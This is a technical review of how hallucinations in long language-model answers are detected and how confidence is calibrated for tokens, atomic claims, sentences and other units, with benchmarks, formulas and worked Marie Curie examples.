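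Even the best probes detected only about 70 per cent of hallucinated entities in long answers while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the others. Obeso and colleagues considered this too unreliable for production. On SimpleQA, they also tried stopping Llama 3.3 70B whenever a token's score passed 0.5. Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 28 to 50 per cent, but the share it attempted fell from 76 to 19 per cent, so it lost more than half of its correct answers.

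The main conceptual limit is that many errors misstate how real things are related. Claude's instructions required an entity to be correct in its context, so Claude should flag "Paris" as Curie's place of death even though Paris exists. But a false explanation of why the US Senate never ratified a treaty may contain no wrong name or date. In such cases Claude sometimes marked a whole clause, which is not really an entity.

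### A token is too small to be true

One objection to scoring tokens is that they don't assert anything. Amit and colleagues illustrate this with matrix multiplication. If an entry should be 135 and the model writes -130, comparing characters or small tokens may give partial credit for the "1" and the "3", though the entry is wrong. If the entry should be -135 and the model writes 135, the mistake is a missing minus sign, so there is no token to mark.

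This is a good argument against labelling single tokens, but not against using their probabilities. Amit and colleagues label the whole matrix entry and combine the probabilities of its tokens. Obeso and colleagues do much the same with entities. I think this is the version of the view worth defending, with token probabilities as the evidence and labels on the smallest spans that can be right or wrong.

 

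### Finding the edges of an error

Everyone agrees where an entry in a matrix begins and ends, but people often disagree about where an error begins and ends in ordinary prose. One annotator may mark "Paris" as the error and another "died in Paris". The standard measure for detectors is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong words that are flagged). A detector that flags "died in Paris" has an F1 of 1 against the second annotator's labels but only 0.5 against the first's.

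*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines 6,461 human-annotated examples from six kinds of task, including summaries, translations and biographies. The highest average F1 among the detectors tested was 0.52 on spans and 0.69 on sentences. GPT-5-mini, prompted to find the errors, scored 0.50 on spans and 0.69 on sentences. Scoring by sentence is more forgiving because a detector that marks the wrong words in the right sentence still gets full credit.

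Much of the difficulty came from the span boundaries and the labels. GPT-5-mini's output overlapped with 75 per cent of the annotated spans, but when it marked too much text, it included 23 extra words on average. GPT-5.4 classified 64 per cent of the spans that GPT-5-mini missed entirely as mistakes by the human annotators, but no expert verified this figure. Huang and Lane did not test probes on hidden states, but *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that such probes score lower at locating individual tokens than at judging a whole response.

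Some newer detectors learn span boundaries as part of the task. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) describes one that labels each token as the beginning of a hallucinated span, the inside of one, or neither. Every flagged span therefore has a definite start and end, though the training labels still depend on where someone chose to mark the boundaries.

Hallucination detectors for mathematical solutions usually score one step at a time, which requires a rule for dividing the solution into steps. Scoring every token removes the need for that rule. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small separate models to do this. On flawed solutions to the Math-500 problems, their smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached a token F1 of 64 per cent, against 55 per cent for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model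 about fifty times its size. But it wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the tokens in correct solutions, while QwQ-32B flagged almost none. The reference labels came from GPT-5 and o3, so the scores measure agreement with those models.

### Who can see the numbers

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use all of these signals, but users of commercial models often can't. Span averaging needs the probability of each generated token, CCP also needs the most likely alternatives, and probes need the hidden states. According to *Lowest Span Confidence*, most commercial interfaces return at most token probabilities, not hidden states.

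Even token probabilities are not always available from OpenAI's models. In a developer forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, users reported that the company's reasoning models had not returned them since o1-preview, and that GPT-5 did not either. A developer who posted *GPT-5.1/5.2* in January 2026 could get them again with reasoning switched off, but received an empty list when requesting output in a fixed format. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got them from GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, but had trouble with the mini version. These user reports, which cover models only up to GPT-5.4, suggest that a developer may have to turn off reasoning, and so lose some accuracy, to get token probabilities.

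A second model can provide a substitute for the missing numbers. The detectors that Min and colleagues built need only the text. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one open model could check another's answers with an AUROC typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of what it achieved on its own model's answers. They did not try this on closed models, and the method adds computation because the second model has to process every answer.

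## The case for scoring atomic claims

Defenders of scoring atomic claims argue that a claim is the smallest piece of text that anyone can check, delete or correct by itself. In a biography of Marie Curie, the sentence "She won two Nobel Prizes and died in Paris in 1934" contains three claims, and only the place of death is wrong. An editor told only that the sentence is wrong still has to find the error. If the sentence is split into claims, the editor can look up where Curie died and correct or delete the place without changing the rest. The token "Paris" is smaller than a claim, but nobody can check it without knowing what is being claimed about Paris.

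*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Someone who labels whole sentences can mark every mixed sentence as unsupported, but then a sentence with one error gets the same label as one that is entirely made up. The alternative is a "partly supported" label, but people disagree about when it applies.

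Graders also seem to agree more about claims than about sentences. Bouchard and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark claims and sentences as right or wrong, then had GPT-4o mark a sample of the same items. The two models agreed on 89 to 92 per cent of claims and 82 to 85 per cent of sentences. Both models can be wrong when they agree, but a test of confidence is harder to interpret when the labels change with the grader.

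Claim scoring also suits commercial models that hide their token probabilities, because its main methods need only text.

### Split, retrieve, label, count

The standard procedure for labelling claims comes from FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues asked three systems of the time for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, and then took four steps:

1. A language model split each biography into short statements with one piece of information each, and human annotators revised the list.
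2. Other annotators looked for each statement in Wikipedia.
3. They labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request.
4. The researchers calculated the share of statements that were supported.

For an answer $y$ with the set of claims $\mathcal{A}_y$ and a knowledge source $\mathcal{C}$, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}]$$

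A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers, so a biography with forty claims counts the same as one with ten. ChatGPT scored 58 per cent overall, with 80 per cent for the best-known people and 16 per cent for the most obscure. All three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography, which a single verdict on each biography could not have shown.

Human labelling cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version, which estimated a system's overall score with an error below 2 per cent. Its individual labels could be wrong more often than that, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. A test of claim confidence is stricter because it needs each label to be right.

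FActScore assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting the first two assumptions. The third is harder to accept, since a wrong place of death counts as much as a wrong number of Nobel Prizes.

### Beyond biographies

In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the approach to other subjects with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of AI oversight that used SAFE, describes how it works. For each claim, a language model writes search queries, reasons over the results in several steps, and labels the claim supported, irrelevant or unsupported.

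*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) objected that both procedures extract everything, including opinions and trivia. SAFE, for example, extracted "3.2 is a number" and split one sentence about a museum on Saint Helena into four overlapping claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to a statement that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. Easy claims can inflate a score, and opinions that no source could support lower it. VeriScore therefore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state.

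| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | All | All, minus those judged irrelevant | Only verifiable ones |
| Pronouns and vague references | Left as they are | Rewritten in a separate step | Resolved during extraction, using nearby sentences |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search, with queries written by a model | Google Search, with the claim as the query |
| Score | Share supported | F1@K | F1@K |

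VeriScore's claims can be larger than FActScore's because each keeps the details needed to identify the event. "Marie Curie died in Paris in 1934" could be one claim, and it would be unsupported because the place is wrong. So the number of claims in an answer depends on the decomposer.

Three raters compared the claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from the same texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. However, the test somewhat favoured VeriScore. Song and colleagues asked the raters to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, and to save time and money they left out SAFE's relevance check, which is meant to remove claims not worth checking.

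F1@K addresses a different weakness. A model can get a perfect FActScore by stating one safe fact and stopping. F1@K combines the share of claims supported, $P$, with a measure of whether the answer contains enough of them. If $S$ claims are supported and a full answer should have $K$, then

$$R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right) \qquad\qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The Curie answer has four supported claims out of five. If $K$ is 8, then $P$ is 0.8, $R$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.62. An answer consisting of one true claim would have a $P$ of 1 but a score of only 0.22. *HalluLens* (2025) cites SAFE's original tests, in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8 per cent, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, against 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. The choice of $K$ matters a good deal, since GPT-4 Turbo's score dropped to 66.4 when $K$ was 178. VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims that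 models produce for each kind of question. F1@K counts true claims whether or not the reader needed them, so it detects short answers better than it detects important omissions.

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, 144 lacked support, but the results contradicted only 9 of those. Most of the rest were too vague to check or included something the results didn't mention. A calibration test with these labels therefore measures whether confidence predicts that a search will find support, so a model that correctly assigns high confidence to an obscure fact could still look overconfident.

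Both procedures remain in use. Bouchard and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare each claim with a Wikipedia article, following FActScore's grading rules, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used VeriScore with GPT-5 as its main measure. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of VeriScore. OpenAI's chart of errors in ChatGPT traffic shows both the number of correct claims per response and the share of incorrect ones. Reporting both also guards against rewarding models for saying less.

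### Calibration for claims and for answers

FActScore and its successors measure how often claims are right. To test confidence, researchers also need a score for each claim and a definition of what makes the scores good. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, define calibration at two levels. Let an answer $x$ contain $N$ claims $c_1, \dots, c_N$, let $y_i$ be 1 if claim $c_i$ is true and 0 if it is false, and let $y$ be the average of these labels. The function $f$ gives the confidence. The model is calibrated at the level of the answer if

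$$\mathbb{P}(y \mid f(x)_y = \beta) = \beta \quad \text{for all } \beta \in [0,1]$$

and at the level of the claim if, for each claim,

$$\mathbb{P}(y_i \mid f(c_i)_{y_i} = \beta_i) = \beta_i \quad \text{for all } \beta_i \in [0,1]$$

The second condition is the usual definition of calibration, with claims as the units. The first is a little odd because $y$ is a share, not an event. As Zhang and colleagues apply it, answers scored 0.8 should have 80 per cent of their claims right on average. This tests factual precision and is much more lenient than measuring how often the whole answer is free of errors.

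Good calibration for answers can hide bad calibration for claims. Suppose every answer has ten claims, and the model gives five of them a confidence of 1 and the other five 0.6. Three of the first five are true, and all of the second five are. Mean confidence and the share of true claims are both 0.8, so calibration is perfect at the level of the answer. At the level of the claim, the ECE is 0.4, and the model is more confident in the claims that are more likely to be false. An editor who checked only the low-confidence claims would find no errors and miss the two false claims in each answer.

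### Comparing a claim with fresh answers

The most direct way to score a claim without access to the model's internals is to average the claim's support across newly sampled answers to the same question. In claim-response entailment, an answer's support is an entailment model's probability that the claim follows from that answer. The calculation below uses invented answers and probabilities for the claim "Marie Curie died in Paris".

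| What the new answer contains about her death | Entailment probability |
|---|---|
| She died in Paris in 1934 | 0.98 |
| She died at a sanatorium in Passy | 0.01 |
| She spent her last years in Paris and died in 1934 | 0.30 |
| She died of aplastic anaemia | 0.03 |
| She died in Paris, aged 66 | 0.97 |

The probabilities add up to 2.29, so the claim's confidence is 0.46. "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes" would score close to 1 if all five answers mentioned both prizes.

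Only the answer with Passy conflicts with the claim. The third and fourth answers leave the place of death open, yet they lower the score almost as much. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such answers should count against a claim, using yes-or-no judgments instead of probabilities. Counting them as lack of support gives 2 out of 5 here, or 0.4. Ignoring them gives 2 out of 3, or 0.67. Counting them worked better on all three datasets for all three of the smaller models they compared. Bouchard and colleagues also found that plain entailment separated true from false claims better than two variants that penalize such answers less.

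A plausible explanation is that models more often leave out facts they don't know well. The score therefore partly measures how prominent a fact is. Zhang and colleagues noticed that vague statements, such as that a person is famous, recur across samples and get high confidence. Specific details in the middle of an answer get lower confidence because each new answer picks different ones. A true detail can thus get low confidence just because it is rarely mentioned.

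Five new answers are usually enough. Bouchard and colleagues found that going from one to three helped noticeably, but answers beyond the fifth added almost nothing.

### Linking claims and samples in a graph

With five yes-or-no judgements, a claim can have only six possible scores, so many claims tie. In *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) looked for more information in the same samples. They split several answers into claims, merged the claims into one set without duplicates, and drew a graph with a point for each answer and each claim. A line connects an answer to every claim it entails. A claim's simple agreement score is its number of lines divided by the number of answers.

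Their best measure was closeness centrality, which also depends on what else the supporting answers contain. In a connected graph with $|V|$ points, it is

$$C(v) = \frac{|V| - 1}{\sum_{u} d(v,u)}$$

where $d(v,u)$ is the smallest number of lines between points $v$ and $u$. The following example has five answers and four claims, all invented for the purpose.

| Claim | Answers that entail it | Share of answers | Closeness |
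|---|---|---|---|
| Won two Nobel Prizes | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Was born in Warsaw | 1, 3, 5 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| Died in Paris | 1, 5 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Taught in Berlin | 2, 4 | 0.4 | 0.38 |

The last two claims tie on simple agreement. The claim about Berlin has lower closeness because it appears only in answers that omit her birthplace, which puts it further from the rest of the graph. Jiang and colleagues found that false claims tend to lie further from other claims. But here the false claim about Paris has higher closeness because it appears next to a true one, so high closeness doesn't guarantee that a claim is true.

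In their tests, closeness beat simple agreement on biographies with all three models. Part of the advantage may have come from breaking ties, since adding the model's stated confidence to the agreement score also helped in most cases. Bouchard and colleagues used entailment probabilities, which already produce fewer ties, and found little room for improvement. Claim-response entailment had an AUROC within 0.01 of the best method for every combination of model and dataset.

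### Asking the model about each claim

The model can also state its confidence in each claim. In one version, the model is shown a single claim and asked to choose one of six phrases, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a rating from 0 to 10. They also asked whether the claim was true, with or without the original passage for context, and used the probability of the token "True" as the score.

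A version that uses less compute has the decomposer write a confidence next to each claim as it extracts it. Jiang and colleagues found that this barely beat chance on biographies, with an AUROC of about 0.54, against 0.68 to 0.75 when they asked about each claim afterwards. Bouchard and colleagues found that stated confidence was still weaker than claim-response entailment for newer models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stated confidence may catch up as models grow, because Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at rating their own claims, while size made little difference to how well agreement among samples worked.

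The table shows the approximate compute needed to score an answer with 25 claims. The first two rows use formulas from Bouchard and colleagues, and the last two follow from the prompts.

| Method | Model calls | Entailment comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment, 10 samples | 11 | 250 |
| Graph, 10 samples | 31 | 750 |
| Stated confidence, one claim at a time | 26 | 0 |
| Stated confidence during splitting | 1 | 0 |

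Some calls generate far more text than others, as a new biography is much longer than "Little chance (20%)". The graph takes about three times as much computation as simple entailment because the claims in every sample must be split and merged. On one modest graphics card, the comparisons for a dataset took Bouchard and colleagues about 7.5 hours with the graph and 2.5 without it. They recommend claim-response entailment as the default because the graph added little accuracy and, with five samples, claim-response entailment needs only 6 calls and 125 comparisons.

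### When every sample is wrong

Agreement among samples does not reveal a falsehood that the model repeats every time. If all five new answers put Curie's death in Paris, the claim will score about 0.98, and more samples would only make the wrong score more stable.

Zhang and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to combine agreement among samples with the model's rating of its own claim. The two scores correlate less with each other than scores of the same type do, so one can sometimes catch what the other misses. Their best method on biographies starts from a weighted average and shifts the weight according to the disagreement. For an agreement score $A$, a self-rating $B$ and a small constant $\gamma$, their formula simplifies to

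$$\text{combined score} = \alpha A + (1-\alpha) B - \gamma (B-A)^2$$

so any disagreement lowers the result. If the samples give "died in Paris" 0.98 but the model rates it only 0.4, equal weights and a $\gamma$ of 0.1 produce 0.66. For Llama 3 8B on biographies, this reduced the ECE to 0.04, from 0.10 for agreement and 0.27 for self-rating. An ordinary weighted average stayed at 0.11. On LongFact, however, the combination was hardly better calibrated than self-rating alone.

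Both scores can show high confidence in a false claim that the model consistently makes, because both come from that model. Defenders of claims can answer that this problem comes from the source of confidence and affects every unit. A model that always puts Curie's death in Paris will also give the word "Paris" a high probability, and its whole answers will agree on it. A claim at least gives an outside checker a definite statement to look up. If such errors are common, a calibration test with independent labels will reveal them, because more than 2% of the claims scored 0.98 will be wrong.

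### Whose claim is it?

The decomposer wrote the claim, so a confidence score for it may not reflect the confidence of the model being tested. This is a serious problem for token probabilities, and the matching that Liu and colleagues used solves it only crudely.

The other methods depend much less on who worded the claim. Entailment compares the claim's meaning with new answers from the tested model. Stated confidence puts the claim to the model as a question, and the model can be more or less sure that Curie died in 1934 regardless of who phrased the sentence. These methods still require that the original answer made the claim.

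Decomposers now seem to extract claims accurately. Two members of Bouchard's team read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. They found that 409 were faithful to the source and that the model had missed only three claims. The sample covers few answers, all short factual texts, but it suggests that decomposers rarely invent claims when splitting such material.

Only 13 of the 410 claims were faithful but made no sense without the surrounding text, though biographies and lists of facts about chemical elements are easy to split into separate claims. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes claims can stand alone, which may not hold in real use. Song and colleagues give an example from a history answer, which says that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. Splitting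 that sentence into separate claims about the impeachment, the precedent and the misconduct would lose the connection between them, which is what the sentence asserts.

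## The case for sentences and other units that keep their context

Splitting a sentence into a list of claims may lose the connections between them, such as the link between Andrew Johnson's impeachment and the precedent it set. It may also lose hedges, dates and conditions. Defenders of scoring sentences argue that all of these are part of what the model asserted, so a score for anything smaller may describe a statement the model never made.

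A simple program can also divide an answer into sentences without changing a word, and it divides the same answer the same way every time. *FactSelfCheck* (2025), which itself scores smaller units, calls judging sentences or passages the most popular approach to classifying hallucinations.

### What splitting can remove

If a model writes that Curie "probably died in Paris" and a decomposer extracts "Marie Curie died in Paris", the guess becomes an assertion, and the verifier marks the model wrong as if it had expressed certainty. Some hedges are especially hard to keep because they contain the main verb of the sentence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives examples such as "August 2011 sounds familiar" and "1964 is what comes to mind". To get a checkable claim from either, a decomposer has to write a new sentence around the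 date, and it can easily drop the doubt.

Hedges are a problem for whole sentences too, because it is unclear what would make "she probably died in Paris" false. It makes sense to count the hedge as part of the confidence rather than the content. A claim-based method can also do this, but only if its decomposer records the hedge.

Splitting a sentence can also lose the link between two facts. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the decomposer to split "A because B" into A and B, so "The trial stopped because two patients died" would become "The trial stopped" and "Two patients died". If the trial stopped for lack of money, the original sentence is false, but the two claims can both be true. The same prompt does forbid rewriting reported intentions as events, so "the company said it would open a factory" must not become "the company opened a factory".

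Splitting a sentence into claims can also drop its conditions. "The infection is fatal if untreated" could become "The infection is fatal", which is a different statement. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a decomposer that treats everything as checkable may also extract examples and hypotheticals, and so penalise a model unfairly.

Decomposers sometimes produce statements that the original text doesn't support. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) used two language models to judge the output of several decomposers. On biographies, more than 99 per cent of the extracted facts were faithful for every method. On 200 GPT-4 answers about more varied and abstract subjects, 3 to 4 per cent of VeriScore's claims were unfaithful, as were 7 to 9 per cent of those from RefChecker, which reduces text to triples of subject, relation and object. These figures probably miss lost links, because a claim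 like "The trial stopped" still follows from the longer sentence it was taken from.

### Comparing sentences with fresh answers

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), an early method for long answers, scored each sentence by checking it against 20 fresh answers to the same prompt. The best version asked ChatGPT whether each fresh answer supported the sentence, and used the share of "no" replies as the sentence's hallucination score. On 238 encyclopedia-style articles written by GPT-3, the scores averaged over each article had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, compared with at most 0.58 for measures based on GPT-3's own token probabilities.

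*LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no question with an entailment model and averaged the sentence scores into one uncertainty score per answer. Earlier methods compared whole answers with each other, which made almost all long answers look alike. Across six models, the correlation between LUQ's uncertainty score and FActScore ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. The correlation is negative because uncertain answers tend to contain fewer correct claims.

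A variant of LUQ that first split the answers into atomic claims did better for all six models, by 0.02 to 0.06. Zhang and colleagues warned that the comparison might be unfair, which would weaken it as evidence for smaller units. Both the variant and FActScore, the measure used to judge it, relied on ChatGPT to split the text. Another variant kept the sentences whole and compared each with the best-matching sentence in every fresh answer. That change alone improved the results by 0.01 to 0.03.

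### One wrong detail in a sentence

The objection that one wrong detail makes a whole sentence count as wrong is weaker if annotators can use a middle label. Annotators for Manakul and colleagues gave a sentence 0 if it was accurate, 0.5 if it contained some errors and 1 if it was entirely hallucinated. They gave the middle label to 33 per cent of 1,908 sentences. On this scale, the Curie answer would be 75 per cent correct, because it has one accurate sentence and one with some errors. That is close to the 80 per cent from counting claims.

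The middle label lowers agreement between annotators. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.60 with three labels and 0.75 when the researchers merged the two labels for inaccurate sentences. They also merged these labels when testing how well their method found non-factual sentences, so the middle label did not help in that test.

A middle label also doesn't show where the error is, though sometimes that hardly matters. In "Take 50 mg twice a day with food", a wrong dose makes the instruction dangerous even if the rest is right, so it is reasonable to reject the whole sentence. But an editor of the Curie biography would want to keep the mention of the Nobel Prizes. A flagged sentence leaves little to check, since FActScore counted only 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence on average. A long document with many flagged sentences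 takes more work, so several methods aim for a unit that locates errors more precisely while keeping the context.

### Factoids and the questions behind them

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out to detect confabulations, by which they mean wrong claims that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They could not simply regenerate each sentence and look for changes, because one version might be about the person's family and the next about their profession. The topic varies even when the model is sure of every fact. They used this procedure instead:

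1. GPT-4 divides a biography into factual statements, or "factoids".
2. A language model writes six questions that each factoid might answer.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. For each question, an entailment model groups the three answers and the original factoid by meaning.
5. The researchers calculate how widely the four statements are spread across the groups, and average the result over the six questions.

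The measure of spread is semantic entropy. If a share $p_k$ of the statements has meaning $k$, then

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy is 0 when all four statements agree, 0.56 when one differs from the other three, 0.69 when they split two against two, and 1.39 when all four differ.

For the factoid "Marie Curie died in Paris in 1934", a model asked where she died might answer "Passy" twice and "Paris" once. Counting the original factoid, each place appears twice, so the entropy is 0.69. Asked for the year, the model might answer "1934" every time, which gives an entropy of 0. The average over the two questions is 0.35, so certainty about the year partly hides the doubt about the place. Factoids with several details therefore have the same problem as sentences, in a milder form.

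Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 21 biographies with 150 factoids, of which 45 were false. It separated true factoids from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each was likely to be true, with or without showing it the fresh answers first. Showing GPT-4 the answers did give slightly higher accuracy once the researchers discarded the least certain fifth of the factoids. The method's errors came mainly from the questions, which sometimes missed an obvious part of the factoid. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it needs 18 answers per factoid, or nearly 130 for an average biography.

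Farquhar and colleagues included the instruction to answer briefly partly because GPT-4 otherwise gave long and heavily hedged answers. The drawback is that their method discards the doubt the model expresses and instead estimates it from disagreement among the short answers.

### Claims too small to ask about

Bouchard and colleagues point out that each of these factoids contains several atomic claims, and they found that the method works poorly on single ones. They use the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" to explain why.

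| Possible question | Problem |
|---|---|
| What was Katherine Ryan's profession? | She has several, so "comedian" is also right |
| Who worked as an actor? | Thousands of people did |
| Was Katherine Ryan an actor? | The question contains the answer |

No question keeps the meaning of the claim, has only one right answer and doesn't give that answer away. If the fresh answers to the first question are "comedian", "writer" and "presenter", the method treats the disagreement as a sign of error, though every answer is true. The original sentence, "Katherine Ryan was a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer", allows the question "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", whose only complete answer is the full list.

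In their tests, questions made from sentences usually gave a higher AUROC than questions made from claims, even though other methods did better on claims. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because each sentence got two questions and each claim got one. Lists are also difficult to score, because a fresh answer that names three of the five professions is incomplete but not wrong, and the method has to count it as either matching the original list or not.

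The example shows a limit only of scoring claims through open questions. Claim-response entailment checks whether fresh answers support the claim, so it needs no such question. Asking the model for its confidence that Katherine Ryan was an actor is also reasonable, because the claim is already stated and the model doesn't have to supply the word "actor" itself.

### Adding only the context a claim needs

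A claim can be easy to ask about and still be too short to check. "Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" comes from a biography of a Swedish footballer, but nothing in the claim identifies her as the footballer. A verifier could therefore find support for it on a page about someone else with the same name. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) uses this case to argue that atomic claims can be too small, and proposes slightly larger units that meet two conditions.

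The first is that the claim must mean the same on its own as it did in the answer, so it has to identify the right Ann Jansson. The second is that it should add as little as possible. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of rewritten claims that meet the first condition, and $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support the claim $m$, the best choice is

$$m^* = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ |\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

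In a claim about Ann Jansson's medal, "the Swedish footballer" is a good way to identify her because most documents about her will mention her profession. Adding her date of birth and club would be a bad choice, since a document could confirm the medal without mentioning either.

Nobody can count all the supporting documents, so Gunjal and Durrett approximate the rule with two prompts. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo names the subject of the claim and uses its stored knowledge to check whether several people or things share that name. If they do, as with "Charles Osgood" but not "Julius Robert Oppenheimer", it chooses a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or year of birth. The second prompt adds that detail to the claim from the original answer.

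They tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a document about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7 per cent for atomic claims and 74.7 per cent for molecular ones. A simpler prompt that asked for standalone claims reached 76.2 per cent, but it tended to add too much context. When people read 25 claims from each method, they judged 52 per cent of the molecular claims both clear and minimal, compared with 16 per cent for the simpler prompt. The verifier still handled only 39 per cent of the unsupported molecular claims correctly, up from 22 per cent for atomic ones.

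Each added detail can be wrong or missing from the evidence. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and Durrett generated documents that supported the original claim but left out a detail that the rewriting had added. Unnecessary additions turned a supported claim into an unsupported one in 1.7 per cent of cases with SAFE's rewriting prompt and 9.6 per cent with the simpler prompt. A long biography has dozens of claims, so even a low rate can produce several such errors.

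### Counting a fact and its qualifiers separately

TriQua keeps a fact's context while a verifier checks it, and divides the fact only when calculating the score. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a sentence puts France's population in 2026 at 64.5 million, not counting the overseas departments. TriQua treats the population as a core fact with two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the territory. The verifier checks all three together and marks any part that is wrong. Each core fact and each qualifier then counts as one unit in the score.

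| Method | Units in the two sentences | Score if only the year is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 2 claims | 1/2 |
| RefChecker | 4 triples | 3/4, if the verifier accepts the population without its context |
| TriQua | 2 core facts and 2 qualifiers | 3/4 |

One of RefChecker's triples gives France's population as 64.5 million but omits the original sentence's qualifier that this excludes the overseas departments. A verifier who compares the triple with a figure that includes them may reject it. VeriScore keeps such context in its claims, but it rejects a whole claim if one qualifier is wrong.

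It isn't always clear which part of such a sentence is wrong. If France had 64.5 million people in some earlier year but not in 2026, an editor could correct either the year or the number. TriQua's score is the same either way, because each correction affects one unit, but the editor will try to fix whichever part the verifier marks as wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested the score on 157 ChatGPT biographies in which people had labelled every atomic claim. They ran each method with five language models and compared its scores with the share of claims that people had marked as supported. The table shows the range across the five models. The mean absolute error is the average distance from the human score, so lower is better.

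| Method | Pearson correlation | Spearman (rank) correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.855–0.905 | 0.853–0.893 | 0.085–0.101 |
| VeriScore | 0.878–0.891 | 0.858–0.875 | 0.087–0.090 |
| TriQua | 0.892–0.908 | 0.873–0.895 | 0.079–0.085 |

TriQua had the lowest error with every model, but it beat VeriScore by at most about one percentage point. RefChecker had a higher rank correlation than TriQua with three of the five models. Scoring each TriQua fact and its qualifiers as a single unit raised the error to between 0.092 and 0.101. This supports counting the qualifiers separately. However, the human scores also came from counting small pieces, which gives methods that count in a similar way an advantage in this test.

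In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave language models short claims together with the evidence needed to check them, and the results favoured leaving the claims whole. With the largest model, checking whole claims gave an F1 of 86.2 per cent, compared with 85.9 for TriQua, 83.6 for VeriScore and 81.1 for RefChecker, which all split claims. With a smaller model, the lead over TriQua grew to about four points. TriQua rejected too many supported claims because it rejected a whole claim if it rejected any part. Because the evidence was supplied, the experiment did not test whether splitting claims helps a verifier find evidence.

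### Splitting only some sentences

A method can also start with sentences and split only those that seem to need it. *AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares each sentence with fresh answers, using an entailment model that gives probabilities for "entailed", "contradicted" and "neutral". AGSC keeps the sentence whole unless "neutral" is the most likely result. When "neutral" is most likely, AGSC looks at the gap between the other two probabilities. A gap above 0.1 suggests the sentence mixes relevant and irrelevant material, so AGSC splits it into atomic claims. If the gap is smaller, AGSC treats the sentence as irrelevant and leaves it out. The probabilities below are invented.

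| Entailed | Contradicted | Neutral | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | not used | Keep whole |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Split |
| 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.01 | Leave out |

AGSC then groups the remaining units by topic and gives more weight to the main topics of the answer. It split only about a quarter of the candidate sentences and took roughly 60 per cent less time than splitting them all. On biographies by GPT-4.1-mini, its uncertainty correlated with FActScore at −0.71, against −0.57 for the version of LUQ that splits everything and −0.55 for the version that uses sentences. But on biographies by Llama 3 70B, splitting everything into atomic claims gave a weaker correlation (−0.24) than using whole sentences (−0.32), while AGSC reached −0.34.

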